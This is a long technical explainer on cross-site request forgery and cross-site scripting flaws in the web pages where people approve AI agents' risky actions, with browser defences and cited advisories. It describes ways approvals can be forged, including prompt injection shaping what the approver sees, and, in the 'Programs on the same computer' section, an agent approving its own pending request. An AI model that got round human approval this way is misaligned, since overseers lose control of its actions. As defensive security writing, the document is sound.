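# Cross-site request forgery and cross-site scripting in human approval interfaces for AI agents

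## What an approval page does and which browser rules protect it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. It can edit files, query databases, send messages or run commands on a server. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers often build agents to stop before a risky action and wait for a person to approve or reject it. An approval page is a web page where that person, the approver, responds.

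An approval page can have the same flaws as any other web page. Two of them can defeat its purpose by producing a recorded approval that no person gave. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), another website makes the approver's browser send an approval, and the server accepts it as the approver's own. In cross-site scripting (XSS), text that the page should only display runs there as code.

*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the network and hosting company Cloudflare, gives four reasons for adding the pause: regulation, oversight of payments and deletions, correction of model errors, and users' confidence. *Human in the Loop*, documentation from the AI infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, lists production deployments, service restarts and data deletion as actions that should wait for consent. Cloudflare's guide gives no figures on how often reviewers catch a bad action, and a person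 who clicks Approve out of habit adds little protection. Even a careful reviewer can't prevent a bad action if the approval can come from a source other than the reviewer.

### One request, from tool call to execution

For example, a developer runs a coding agent on her laptop and tells it to ship a fix to her company's web shop. After editing the code, the model issues a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments. This call names the function that runs shell commands and passes it a command to deploy to the production server. The agent program requires approval for this function, so it stores a pending request, number 42, containing the function's name and arguments, and stops.

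The same program includes a small web server, which serves the approval page at 127.0.0.1, port 4100. This is a loopback address, which reaches only programs on the same computer. The page shows the command, the model's one-sentence explanation of it, and two buttons. When the developer clicks Approve, her browser sends a POST (the type of web request that normally submits a change) to the decision endpoint, the server address for recording approvals and denials. The POST carries the id 42 and the word "approve". The server updates the pending request, and the agent program runs the command.

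Common agent frameworks have the same parts under other names. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation describes a software layer that checks each tool call against a policy and, if the policy requires it, halts the agent and saves its state. In one example, the model calls three tools in a single turn. The tool that reads data runs at once, while the tools that write a file and execute a database command each wait. LangChain identifies each waiting call by its id, name and arguments. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a software kit that likewise pauses the run and later resumes it from the same state, even if a second agent working inside the first made the call.

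In Cloudflare's version for agents that write code, the runtime records the method and arguments of the pending call and stops before the tool executes. After approval, it reruns the code from the start, replays the results of calls that had already finished, and executes the approved call. Cloudflare expects some kinds of approval to take minutes and allows others to take months or years. A request stays exposed to a forged answer for as long as it is pending.

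In all of these designs, the agent program has no contact with the approver and acts on a stored decision. Any request that the decision endpoint accepts records the same "approved" as a real click, so the security of the design depends on which requests the endpoint accepts.

Network-AI, a released program that coordinates several agents, closely resembles the example. According to *CVE-2026-58482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), its approval inbox listens on 127.0.0.1 by default and takes approvals as POST requests that include the pending request's id. The entry gives a held shell command as an example of a pending request. It reports a flaw in the inbox that let other websites approve requests.

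### Where approvers meet these requests

A local web interface like the developer's serves one person on one machine. A company with many agents is more likely to want a web dashboard, where several people sign in over a network and work through a list of requests. Cloudflare's guide includes sample code for a dashboard that shows each pending request as a card with an amount, a description, the requester's name, and buttons to approve or reject it.

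A consent page grants broader permission. On it, a person lets a client program, such as an AI application, use their account, and one click may cover many later actions. Consent pages often appear where applications reach outside services through a shared protocol such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external data and tools. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, developers expose their data through MCP servers, and AI applications connect to those servers as MCP clients.

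Some systems send the approver a link by chat or email. The safe kind of link only opens an approval page, where the approver submits the decision in a separate POST request. A link that approves the action when fetched is hazardous even without an attacker, because mail scanners and chat previews fetch links automatically. *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* on MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers, advises against using GET, the request type behind an ordinary link, for any request that changes something on the server.

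The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, lets developers choose the form of the approval interface. It doesn't have to be a web page, and a prompt in a terminal window is not exposed to CSRF or XSS. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients show the call's inputs before sending it. Both are "should" clauses, so an application may do neither. However, clients must treat a server's annotations, its own account of how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they trust the server.

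### How the browser separates the approval page from other pages

The developer has the approval page open in one tab and unrelated websites in others. Her browser keeps them apart mainly by origin, the combination of scheme (http or https), host and port. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the HTML standard, treats pages with the same origin as mutually trusted and holding the same authority, and pages with different origins as potentially hostile to each other.

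A site is a broader unit than an origin because it ignores the port and, for ordinary domain names, groups subdomains together. MDN's *Site* notes that the rules for SameSite cookies, which limit when a browser attaches cookies to requests from other sites, work by site and take the scheme into account. The difference between site and origin matters on a developer's laptop, where several local servers may run on different ports.

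| Page open in the developer's browser | Same origin as the approval page? | Same site? |
|---|---|---|
| History page: http, 127.0.0.1, port 4100 | Yes | Yes |
| Test server for another project: http, 127.0.0.1, port 5173 | No | Yes |
| The approval server under its other name: http, localhost, port 4100 | No | No |
| A news website: https, public domain name | No | No |

A same-site check treats the test server as part of the approval system, even though the server may run code from a different project. WHATWG recommends same-origin checks over same-site checks when developers can use either.

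A cookie is a small piece of data that a server gives to the browser, which sends it back with later requests to that server. Suppose the approval server sets a cookie containing a session ID when the developer signs in. When a POST request arrives with that cookie, the server treats the request as hers. The browser decides which cookies to send mainly by where the request is going, so a request that another page started can also carry the cookie, unless the cookie's settings prevent it.

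Some approval servers have no sign-in, on the mistaken assumption that only the machine's owner can reach a loopback address. A stranger on the internet cannot connect directly to port 4100 on the developer's laptop, but a web page from that stranger runs in the developer's browser, which can. The blog Educated Guesswork makes the general point that a browser's authority can come from its access to network addresses that an attacker cannot reach directly, as well as from cookies.

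The same-origin policy is the browser's main restriction on what a document or script from one origin may do with material from another. According to web.dev's *Same-origin policy*, part of Google's guidance for web developers, a page may usually embed material from another origin but not read it. A script on the news website therefore cannot read the deployment command on the approval page.

That restriction also blocks some legitimate uses, so cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) lets a server make exceptions. The server adds a header to its response that names another origin whose scripts may read it. If the developer's company ran a central dashboard on its own domain, the approval server could allow only that dashboard's origin. A server can also send a wildcard, which lets scripts from any website read responses to requests made without cookies or other credentials. If an approval server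 with no sign-in sent a wildcard, any website the developer visited could read the list of pending requests.

CORS restricts reading cross-origin responses more than sending cross-origin requests. For many cross-origin requests, the browser first sends a preliminary request, called a preflight, and sends the actual request only if the server allows it. But a request that looks like a plain form submission needs no preflight, because web forms could already submit to any origin before CORS existed, as MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)* explains. The server still receives the request, and the browser only withholds the response from the page that sent it. An approval takes effect when the server receives it, so the sender doesn't need the response.

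CSRF exploits this gap. In the example, the developer opens an unrelated website, which makes her browser send an approval for request 42, and the deployment runs although she never looked at the approval page. Whether this works depends on the cookie's settings, the server's checks and whether the other site can supply the right request id.

An XSS attack runs code inside the approval page. MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)* attributes every such attack to a website that accepts input an attacker could have written and includes it in a page without making sure that it cannot run as code. If the approval page included the model's explanation of the deployment without this safeguard, any code in the explanation would run in the developer's browser with the page's origin. It could read the other pending requests, change the command on the screen, or send the approval itself. The same-origin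 policy does not prevent this, because only one origin is involved. The basic fix is output encoding, which converts characters so that the browser displays the input as text instead of running it.

### What needs protection

The obvious target is the decision, which includes approvals, denials and the recorded name of the approver. A forged denial can stall urgent work, and a false name in the log can put the blame on the wrong person. The name can easily be wrong when the browser supplies it, as in Cloudflare's sample dashboard, where the Approve button always sends the name "admin". That is fine for a demonstration, but a production server should take the approver's identity from the signed-in session.

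The text on the page needs protection because the approver has little other information to judge by. It should be complete and match what will run, a property called faithful display. Faithful display can fail even without an attacker. Cloudflare advises developers to show the action with all its arguments, but its sample cards show only a summary, and the code behind them sets every amount to zero, which a comment marks as a placeholder. A developer who missed the comment would show approvers a $0 heading above a description with the real amount.

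The settings that determine when the agent must ask for approval may be more useful to an attacker than any single decision. In LangChain, these settings map each tool's name to a value, and the value "false" lets the tool run without review. If the developer could also edit these settings on her approval page, an attacker could forge one request that sets the shell tool to "false" and would not need to forge approvals for later shell commands. An endpoint that changes these settings needs at least as much protection as the decision endpoint.

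Pending requests can contain file paths, customer records, internal server names and sometimes passwords that someone has put into a command. An attacker who can only read the page still learns what the agent is about to do and the ids of the pending requests.

### The supervised agent writes the supervisor's page

Web developers have dealt with CSRF and XSS for many years, and most of what they know applies to approval pages. The difference is that much of the text on an approval page comes from the system the reader is supervising. The model supplies the arguments and usually the explanation, and an MCP server may supply the tool's title and description. On a bank's confirmation page, by contrast, the customer supplies the payee and the amount, and the bank writes the rest.

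Outsiders can also influence that text. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a bug report, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose the developer's agent reads a public bug report before it prepares the fix. Whoever wrote the report may then influence the deployment command, the model's explanation of it, or both. The attacker doesn't need an account on the developer's laptop or any contact with her.

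An attacker who already steers the agent can still gain a lot from a flaw in the approval page. Developers add human approval partly because a model can be wrong or misled, so the page has to work when the model has failed. On a sound page, the developer can refuse a harmful command that the attacker proposes, but an XSS flaw can let script in the proposal approve the command without her. Even plain text with no code in it can mislead her, for instance by describing a production deployment as a test.

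Newer designs increase the risk by letting outside servers provide whole interfaces. The Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), a post on the project's blog, introduces an extension that lets a server supply interactive HTML, which the host application displays in a sandboxed frame. Any action that starts inside the frame goes through the same consent path as a direct tool call. Under the HTML standard, a sandbox can force this content into its own origin, which prevents it from reading the surrounding page. An approval page that prints the model's text beside its own Approve button has no such boundary, so its safety depends on how it encodes that text.

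## When another site can send an approval: what browser rules predict

Another website can forge an approval only when three conditions hold together:

- The approver's browser will send the request.
- The server accepts authority that comes with the request whether or not the approver intended it. A session cookie is authority of this kind, and so is the mere ability to reach a loopback address.
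- The other site knows, or can read, every value that the request must contain.

In the 2025 analysis *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, open-source maintainer Valsorda calls this a confused deputy attack because the browser holds the person's authority and uses it for someone else. A defence works if it removes at least one of the conditions the attack needs.

The developer's approval page fails on all three. The decision endpoint takes an ordinary form POST. Browsers have always let any page send one to any address, although newer limits on local network access now block some of these requests. If the server relies on a session cookie with no SameSite setting, her browser may attach that cookie to the other site's request. If the server has no sign-in, the other site only needs to reach port 4100 to send an approval.

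To forge an approval, a site must also send the right values. Anyone who has installed the same program knows the default port, the path and the word "approve". Only the id is specific to this request, and a site can guess an id such as 42 if the server numbers requests in order. A long random id prevents guessing, but it makes a poor secret because developers put ids in logs, notification links and the agent's records. An endpoint that changes the approval settings may not need an id. *Loopback Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, that let any web page switch a local assistant to full access.

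### What CORS leaves open

CORS mainly controls who can read a response, which a forger doesn't need to do, so it protects against forged requests less than developers sometimes expect. It does restrict requests that a form could not produce, such as a DELETE request or one with a custom header, because the browser sends these only after the server has approved a preflight. A form can declare only three content types (the two standard form encodings and plain text). A script that declares JSON therefore triggers a preflight, which gives some protection to an endpoint that accepts only JSON.

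The protection disappears if the server parses the body as JSON regardless of the content type the request declares. A request labelled as plain text needs no preflight, and the server still reads the JSON inside it. OSV's *GHSA-x462-jjpc-q4q4* (2026), an advisory about the agent framework PraisonAI, reports this fault in an endpoint that starts agent runs. The endpoint also had no authentication and sent a wildcard CORS header, so any website could start a run on a visitor's machine and read the output. The advisory recommends removing the wildcard, adding authentication and rejecting requests that do not declare JSON. It treats the content-type check as an extra layer, which seems right, because a permissive CORS setting can let other sites send requests that do declare JSON.

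On an approval server with no sign-in, random ids would give no protection if the server sent a wildcard CORS header, because another site could read them from the list of pending requests. It could also read any secret printed in the page. If the server's preflight responses also allow every origin and header, scripts on other sites can send requests that forms cannot. GitLab's *GHSA-mxjx-28vx-xjjj* (2026) reports a wildcard on every route of the Network-AI approval inbox, which had no authentication.

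A server that needs cookies on cross-origin requests cannot use the wildcard and must name the origins it trusts. Y-Security's *Cross-Site Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a copy of the guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), warns against a pattern that allows every subdomain. With such a pattern, anyone who took over an abandoned subdomain would get the same access as the company's own pages.

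### SameSite cookies and neighbouring ports

Browsers never send a cookie marked SameSite=Strict with a cross-site request. They send one marked Lax when the person follows an ordinary link from another site, but not with a cross-site POST. With either setting, a POST from the news website reaches the approval server without the developer's session cookie, and a server that requires a session rejects it.

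Neither setting separates two ports on the same computer, so the browser attaches the approval cookie to requests from the test server's page. A compromised package in the test project could exploit that. Cookies aren't restricted by port either, so when the developer opens the test page at 127.0.0.1, her browser sends the approval session cookie to the test server, where a malicious program could reuse it directly.

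Subdomains create the same problem for a company dashboard. Valsorda gives the example of an old marketing blog, where an attacker may find an XSS flaw much more easily than in an admin panel. The difference between http and https also matters, because someone who controls the network can serve anything on a plain http address. Chrome has treated the two as different sites when applying SameSite rules since 2020, but according to Valsorda, Firefox and Safari never adopted that change.

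Developers should also set the SameSite attribute explicitly, because sources disagree about browser defaults. According to Y-Security's copy of the OWASP guidance, Chrome made Lax the default in 2020, and Firefox and Edge followed. Valsorda describes the rollout as mostly a failure because it broke sign-in systems and left some browsers with weaker defaults that still allow cross-site POSTs.

The OWASP guidance allows SameSite as the sole main defence only in narrow cases. Among other conditions, the application must not share its site with any host or service that the application's owner doesn't fully control. A developer's laptop with several local servers rarely meets that condition. SameSite does nothing on an approval server with no sign-in, because there is no cookie for the browser to withhold.

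### Checking where a request came from

The server can instead check the origin of the page that started the request. Browsers put that origin in the Origin header of a POST, and scripts cannot change the header. The approval server compares the header with its own origin, http://127.0.0.1:4100, and rejects the request unless the two match.

The server must compare the whole origin, because a prefix check would accept a longer hostile domain that starts with the right name. Browsers sometimes send "null" as the origin, for example after certain redirects, and Valsorda says servers must treat it as cross-origin. Some developers accept "null" to avoid rejecting legitimate visitors, but the OWASP guidance says attackers can exploit this. A server behind a proxy may not know its own public address, so someone has to configure that address.

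Sec-Fetch-Site, a newer header, removes much of this work because the browser compares the two origins itself. The header's value is "same-origin", "same-site", "cross-site" or "none", which means that the person started the request directly, for instance from a bookmark. All major browsers have sent it since 2023, but only to https addresses and to the local computer. Willison (2025), a software developer, reports that a Firefox security engineer confirmed that localhost qualifies without https. A dashboard at a plain http address on an office network doesn't receive the header.

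Valsorda recommends checking requests in this order:

1. Allow GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which should never change anything.
2. Allow the request if its Origin is on a list of trusted origins.
3. If Sec-Fetch-Site is present, allow "same-origin" and "none" and reject everything else.
4. If both Sec-Fetch-Site and Origin are missing, allow the request, because no current browser sent it.
5. Otherwise, allow the request only if the host and port in Origin match the Host header, which names the server that the browser meant to reach.

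On the developer's laptop, the browser labels the request from her own click "same-origin", and the approval server accepts it. The browser labels a POST from the news website "cross-site" and one from the test server "same-site", and the approval server rejects both. This check therefore distinguishes between the two ports, which SameSite cookies do not.

The programming language Go (2025) includes the same logic in its standard library, under the name CrossOriginProtection. Willison replaced the anti-forgery tokens in his data publishing tool Datasette with a Sec-Fetch-Site check in 2026. Lock, in *Automatic CSRF protection based on Fetch Metadata headers*, describes a similar addition to a preview of Microsoft's ASP.NET Core web framework. These checks are attractive because developers don't have to change every form.

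The published advice differs on requests without either header. Go allows them so that command-line tools and other programs keep working. The OWASP guidance recommends blocking them at sensitive endpoints. Blocking does little harm at a decision endpoint that only the approval page uses, because no other program needs access. It also guards against proxies that strip the headers, which the guidance describes as common. It does not stop a local program, which can set any headers.

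Origin checks can also fail because they don't cover every route. In the MLflow case, according to Crosley, the server checked origins only on paths with a certain prefix, and the new assistant used a different one. He suggests an automated test that goes through every registered route and fails if any lacks protection.

### Secrets that another site cannot supply

To forge an approval, the other site must know every value in the request, and an anti-forgery token adds one it doesn't know. When the developer signs in, the server generates a long random value, stores it with her session and places it in the approval page. The page sends the token back with each decision, and the server rejects any decision whose token is missing or wrong. The news website can make her browser send a POST, but it can't supply the token because the same-origin policy prevents the site from reading the approval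 page.

The defence therefore depends on keeping the token secret. A loose CORS rule can expose it, and so can putting it in a URL, because URLs end up in browser history and server logs. Code injected into the approval page through an XSS flaw can read the token or press the approval button itself. Developers also have to add the token to every form and script that changes something, and they may miss one.

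Some servers avoid storing the token by sending the same random value in a cookie and in the request body, then checking that the two match. On a laptop this is risky. The test server on port 5173 can set a cookie for 127.0.0.1, and if it plants a value of its own, it can put the same value in a forged request. The OWASP guidance repairs this by tying the token to the session. With a secret key k, a session identifier s and a random value r, the server issues

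token = HMAC(k, s, r) together with r,

where HMAC is a function whose output nobody can compute without the key. On each request, the server recomputes the result from the current session and compares. A token from the attacker's own session then fails in the developer's. A signature that leaves out the session doesn't help, as Valsorda points out, because the attacker can sign in, obtain a valid signed pair and plant that.

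With a bearer header, the server checks a secret instead of a cookie. The approval page's script adds the secret to the Authorization header of each request. The browser doesn't attach this header by itself when another site starts a request, so the server can reject requests that lack the secret. If another site's script tries to set the header, the browser sends a preflight first. However, the page still has to obtain the secret, and if the server gives it to anyone who loads the page, any of them can use it to send approvals. An XSS flaw exposes the secret here too.

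A simpler variant requires a custom header, which can have any value. A plain form on another site can't add the header, and a script there can't add it without passing a preflight. This works as long as the server's CORS settings don't let untrusted sites pass the preflight.

### WebSocket connections and DNS rebinding

Many agent interfaces use a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so the server can push new requests to the page immediately and the page can send decisions back. Browsers do not apply CORS to WebSockets, so a page on any origin can try to open one. If the server accepts, that page can read and send messages. A hostile page could learn the id of a pending request and approve it over the same connection.

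The browser includes the Origin header in the request that opens a WebSocket connection, and the server must check it there. General CSRF software may not do this. For example, CrossOriginProtection allows every GET request, and a WebSocket to a plain http server opens with a GET. A developer who relies on CrossOriginProtection for her POST endpoint still needs a separate Origin check for the WebSocket. A SameSite cookie keeps public websites from using her session, but a page on another local port can still use it.

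DNS rebinding is another way around origin checks. DNS translates domain names into network addresses. In a rebinding attack, a hostile domain first points to the attacker's server and later to 127.0.0.1, where the approval server runs. The browser defines an origin by name, not by numeric address, so it treats the approval server as part of the hostile site. Scripts from that site can then read the approval page, take an anti-forgery token from it and add any header the attacker chooses.

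Comparing Origin with Host fails here because both contain the hostile domain. Checking Sec-Fetch-Site doesn't help either, because the browser doesn't send that header to a plain http address under an ordinary domain name, so the check falls back to comparing Origin with Host.

A Host allowlist solves the problem. The approval server accepts only requests whose Host header is 127.0.0.1:4100 or localhost:4100, and it applies this check to requests for pages and lists too. A required sign-in also limits the damage, because the browser stores the session cookie under 127.0.0.1 and won't send it with requests to the hostile name. The allowlist doesn't stop ordinary CSRF, because the forged request goes to the correct address with the correct Host header. Crosley therefore recommends checking both Host and Origin on local agent services.

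### Approval links and hidden frames

If fetching a link is enough to approve an action, most of these defences fail at the same time. The browser sends a Lax cookie when the approver follows a link from another site. CrossOriginProtection and most token checks let GET requests through because their designers assume that a GET changes nothing. If the browser also attaches the cookie to requests for embedded images, which it fetches by GET, another site can send the approval without a click.

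Mail scanners cause a related failure. A scanner runs on another machine without the approver's cookie, so it can approve something only if the link itself carries the authority to approve, usually as a long secret in the URL. Developers often build such links so that a manager can approve from a phone without signing in. The secret stops outsiders from guessing the link, but the scanner has the whole link. A strict Sec-Fetch-Site check may not help, because the request from a link opened in a desktop mail program can have the value "none", as a request from a bookmark does. A link that only opens the approval page avoids the problem.

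If the approval page's script reads an address or an action from the link and sends a request as soon as it loads, an attacker can write a link that makes the page forge its own approval. The OWASP guidance calls this client-side CSRF. The forged request comes from the right origin with a valid token, so the server can't distinguish it from a real approval. To prevent this, the script should take only an id from the link, check its format, and use it just to display the agent's request. The page must then wait for a real click before sending an approval.

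In clickjacking, the other site places the approval page in a transparent frame over its own content. The approver thinks she is pressing a button on the visible page, but her click lands on Approve. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the request's values, because the real approval page supplies them. Anti-forgery tokens, Origin checks and Sec-Fetch-Site checks all pass, because the request comes from the approval page.

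The defence against framing is the frame-ancestors rule in Content Security Policy (CSP), a response header that restricts what a page may load and which origins may frame it. Setting the rule to 'none' forbids all framing. A SameSite cookie gives partial protection, because the approval page loads without the session when a public website frames it. The cookie doesn't help if the server has no sign-in or if the framing page is on another local port. Even with the frame-ancestors rule, a site could open the approval page in a full window just as the approver is about to click, which is a reason to keep the Approve button inactive for a moment after the page appears.

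### Browser permission for local network access

Browsers have begun to ask users for permission before a public website contacts their computer or network. Chrome (2025) announced its prompt as protection against CSRF attacks on routers and other private devices. In *Intent to Ship*, Thompson (2025) planned the prompt for Chrome 141, but a later summary from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, dates the change to version 142.

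MDN's *Local network access* explains that the browser sorts addresses into public, local (such as a printer on the office network) and loopback. A public page needs permission to reach a local or loopback address, and a local page needs it to reach loopback. The rules cover script requests, embedded resources, frames and WebSockets. A page served over plain http cannot ask for permission, so its requests to these addresses fail. According to the network-testing company Visualware, the browser classifies a name by the address it resolves to, so a public name that points to 127.0.0.1 counts as loopback. The permission therefore also helps against DNS rebinding.

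Chrome's version does not cover some requests that matter for approval pages. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), a notice and discussion from February and March, states that Chrome does not restrict main-frame navigations, in which the whole tab moves to a new address. An ordinary form submission is such a navigation, so unless Chrome has changed this since, it shows no prompt for the simplest forged approval, a form POST to port 4100. At that time, Chrome also showed no prompt when a page on the local network contacted loopback, although MDN's description includes that case. Pages on the same computer are exempt by design, so the test server needs no permission.

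Chrome added WebSocket coverage later, in version 147, according to Visualware's support page, and Mozilla's beta notes list it for Firefox 154. According to Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox*, Firefox first enabled the wider protection in version 149 for people who had chosen strict tracking protection, with a gradual rollout planned from version 151. CyberInsider reports that it became the default for desktop users in version 153. As of February 2026, Chrome's engineers had received no official position from the developers of WebKit, Safari's engine.

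An approval server can't rely on its user having one of these browsers or refusing the permission. Someone who clicks Allow so that a video-call site can find a local device also gives that site access to other local servers. The permission is useful extra protection, but the server still has to reject forged requests itself.

### Programs on the same computer

These defences all depend on a browser that follows the rules. A program running on the developer's laptop can contact port 4100 directly and set Origin, Host and Sec-Fetch-Site to the expected values. If the page has no sign-in, the program can also load it and copy the anti-forgery token. If one of the agent's tools can run code or make web requests without review, the agent could approve request 42 itself. The Network-AI advisory lists a process on the same machine among the parties that could approve actions through Network-AI's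 inbox.

Preventing an agent from approving its own actions requires authentication with a credential that the agent cannot read. That rules out a password in a configuration file the agent can open, or a token the server prints to a terminal whose output the agent receives. The agent may also be able to read the developer's session cookie, because browsers store cookies on disk under her user account, and the agent often runs under that same account. An agent that controls the developer's own browser can click Approve in her session without reading a credential.

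The agent therefore needs to run in a separate environment, such as a container or another user account, with no access to the developer's files or browser and preferably no network route to the decision endpoint. Crosley recommends such sandboxes to limit what a hijacked agent can do, and they also protect the approval credential. For the riskiest actions, the server can require the approver to authenticate again, which OWASP considers a strong defence against CSRF but a burden on users. A security key that needs a physical touch is better for this than a saved password, which the agent might find.

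| Request | Defences that stop it | Defences that let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Form POST from a public website | Anti-forgery token; Origin or Sec-Fetch-Site check; bearer header; SameSite cookie if the server requires sign-in | Host allowlist; frame-ancestors; Chrome's local network prompt, as of early 2026 |
| Form POST from another port on the same computer | Session-bound anti-forgery token; check for the exact origin; bearer header | SameSite cookie; Host allowlist; local network prompt |
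| Link that approves on GET | Moving the decision to a POST | Lax cookie; token and header checks that skip GET |
| WebSocket from another site | Origin check when the connection opens; secret that the page must send | CORS; header checks that skip GET |
| DNS rebinding | Host allowlist; required sign-in | Comparing Origin with Host; custom header; anti-forgery token on a page without sign-in |
| Click in a hidden frame | frame-ancestors | Anti-forgery token; Origin and Sec-Fetch-Site checks |
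| Local program, including the agent | Authentication with a credential the program cannot read | Header checks; CORS; SameSite; frame-ancestors; browser prompts |

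## When model output runs as code: what rendering rules predict

The defences against forged requests work only if all the code running in the approval page is the server's own. An XSS flaw lets other code run there. The browser receives the page as one string, with nothing to show which characters the developer wrote and which came from the model.

OWASP lists *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* among the main risks in language-model applications. It advises developers to treat the model like any other user, because whoever influences the prompt also influences the output.

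### Which fields are untrusted

The labels around a command are also a risk, though a less obvious one than the command itself. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3503* (2026), an advisory about PraisonAI's approval page, recommends encoding the tool name, the risk level, the agent name, and the name and value of every argument. A more detailed approval page has more fields to encode.

| Field | Who may have written it |
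|---|---|
| Tool name, title and description | The developer or an outside MCP server |
| Argument names | The tool's developer, or the model if the tool accepts free-form arguments |
| Argument values | The model, often copying from files, web pages or messages |
| Agent name | The developer, a user, or another agent that started this one |
| Risk label | The agent program, a plug-in, or a model that rates requests |
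| Explanation | The model |
| File differences | The model and anyone who contributed to the file |
| Logs | Any program or remote server whose messages the agent recorded |
| Tool results | Whoever controls the web page, email or database record that the tool read |

Displaying a file diff can run unintended code even without an attacker. The developer's agent is fixing a web shop, so an ordinary change may well contain script elements. If the approval page fails to encode the change, the browser could run the shop's code as part of that page.

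The server can shorten the list a little, for instance by choosing the risk label from a fixed set and showing "unknown" for anything else. Text is not safe merely because it comes from the server's own database. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* describes a customer who plants code in an address field and then phones support, whose billing screen loads the address from a trusted internal service. A pending request can likewise hold the model's text until the approver opens the page.

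### The path of one argument value

Suppose the agent adds a note to the deployment command, and the note contains the word "hotfix" between HTML bold tags. The tags are harmless but useful for testing the page. A correct page shows the developer the tags as the model wrote them, while a faulty one shows "hotfix" in bold without the tags.

1. The model writes the command as a string in a tool call, usually in JSON. JSON has rules for quotation marks and backslashes but allows angle brackets, so the tags pass through.
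2. The agent program decodes the JSON and stores the string in pending request 42. It is still only text.
3. The server builds the page. If it pastes the string into its HTML unchanged, the browser reads the tags as markup. The PraisonAI flaw arose here.
4. In many dashboards, the server instead sends the pending request as JSON, and a script in the page displays it. The response must declare itself as JSON. If it declares HTML, the browser parses the text as a page when someone opens that address directly.
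5. The page's script inserts the string. If it assigns the string to an element's textContent property, the browser creates plain text. If it uses innerHTML, the browser parses the string as HTML.
6. Other code may handle the string later, such as a syntax highlighter or a search box that marks matches. A script that reads the text back from the page gets the original characters, without any encoding. If it reinserts them through innerHTML, safe text becomes markup.

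The right time to encode text is just before it enters the page, when its destination is known. OWASP advises against encoding everything on arrival because a general filter has no information about the text's destination, and because a later step may encode the text again. In its example, this second encoding garbled the surname O'Hara. Encoding on arrival is even worse for an approval system because the stored string is also the command the agent will run, so the shell would receive HTML codes in place of characters such as "&" and "<".

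### Why each context needs its own encoding

Browsers parse HTML, URLs, style rules and JavaScript differently, so an encoding that is safe in one place may do nothing in another.

| Where the text goes | Example on the approval page | Treatment | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between HTML tags | The deployment command | Convert &, <, >, " and ' to HTML codes | Encoding twice, so the approver sees the codes |
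| An HTML attribute | The full command in a tooltip | Use attribute encoding and put quotation marks around the value | Leaving out the quotation marks, so a space ends the value |
| One value in a URL | A search term in a link to the history page | Percent-encode the value, then encode the attribute | Percent-encoding the whole URL |
| A complete URL | A link to a bug report that the model cites | Allow only http and https, then encode the attribute | Relying on encoding, which leaves the URL's scheme unchanged |
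| A string inside a script | The pending request, as data for the page's own script | Use an encoder made for JavaScript strings inside HTML | Escaping only the quotation marks |

Some URL schemes, such as `javascript:`, make the browser run code when someone follows a link. HTML encoding doesn't prevent this, because the browser decodes the attribute before it follows the link. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* therefore checks the scheme of a client's logo URL, then encodes the result.

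Attributes that hold event handlers have the same problem. The browser decodes HTML-encoded text in the attribute before interpreting it as JavaScript, so the encoding has no effect by the time the code runs. It is safer to register a fixed handler function and pass it the model's text as data.

The HTML parser and the JavaScript parser both read the text inside a script element. The HTML parser looks for the closing tag and ignores JavaScript's quotation marks, so the model's text can end the script even from within a correctly quoted string. The easiest fix is to keep the pending request out of the script and load it separately as JSON.

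Encoding can't make untrusted text safe everywhere in a page. OWASP's list of unsafe places includes HTML comments, tag names, attribute names and code itself. A general-purpose approval page can easily put text in one of these places because it doesn't know in advance which arguments a tool has. A developer might turn each argument's name into an attribute name, when she should display it as text in a table cell. OWASP counts the class attribute as safe because it can't run code, but a risk label inserted directly into it could select one of the page's own styles, including one that hides text.

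Web frameworks such as React encode text by default, and React 19 also blocks javascript: URLs in links. These frameworks all have ways to insert raw HTML that bypass these protections, such as React's dangerouslySetInnerHTML. A small approval server that builds its page by joining strings doesn't have these protections at all.

### Encoding for commands, sanitizing for Markdown

Commands, arguments, diffs and logs need to be encoded rather than sanitized, because the approver must see every character. A sanitizer deletes markup that its rules classify as unsafe, so the approver could approve a command without seeing all of it.

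Models often write their explanations in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists, links and code. Encoding an explanation would be safe but would show the raw notation, and a long explanation is easier to read with its formatting. To display the formatting, the page has to accept some HTML, and a sanitizer limits how much.

OWASP recommends DOMPurify, a sanitizer from the security firm Cure53. According to its documentation, DOMPurify permits HTML, CSS, vector graphics and mathematical markup by default. It removes the code from an image tag but keeps the image. Most explanations on an approval page need only a short list of permitted elements, such as paragraphs, lists, emphasis and code.

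The shorter list also removes markup that can do harm without running code. Style rules could cover the real command with other text. If the sanitizer kept forms and buttons, the explanation could include a button labelled "Show details" that submits an approval. Origin and Sec-Fetch-Site checks would accept that request because it comes from the approval page. An anti-forgery token would stop it, since whoever wrote the explanation doesn't know the token.

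Browsers now have a built-in sanitizer, the setHTML method, which cleans HTML as it inserts it. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) announced its release in Firefox 148, the first browser to ship the standardized version. In Mozilla's example, the default settings remove an image tag. Cure53's more recent documentation says that many browsers now ship the feature. An approval page can use setHTML where it exists and DOMPurify elsewhere, but it should give both the same list of permitted elements.

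### The order of the Markdown pipeline

Sanitizing must come after the conversion from Markdown to HTML. A Markdown link or image contains no HTML, so a sanitizer that runs first sees only ordinary text and leaves it alone. The converter then turns that text into a working link or image that nothing has checked. The safe order is:

1. Convert the complete Markdown text to HTML.
2. Apply any syntax highlighting or other changes to the HTML.
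3. Sanitize the result.
4. Insert it into the page without further changes.

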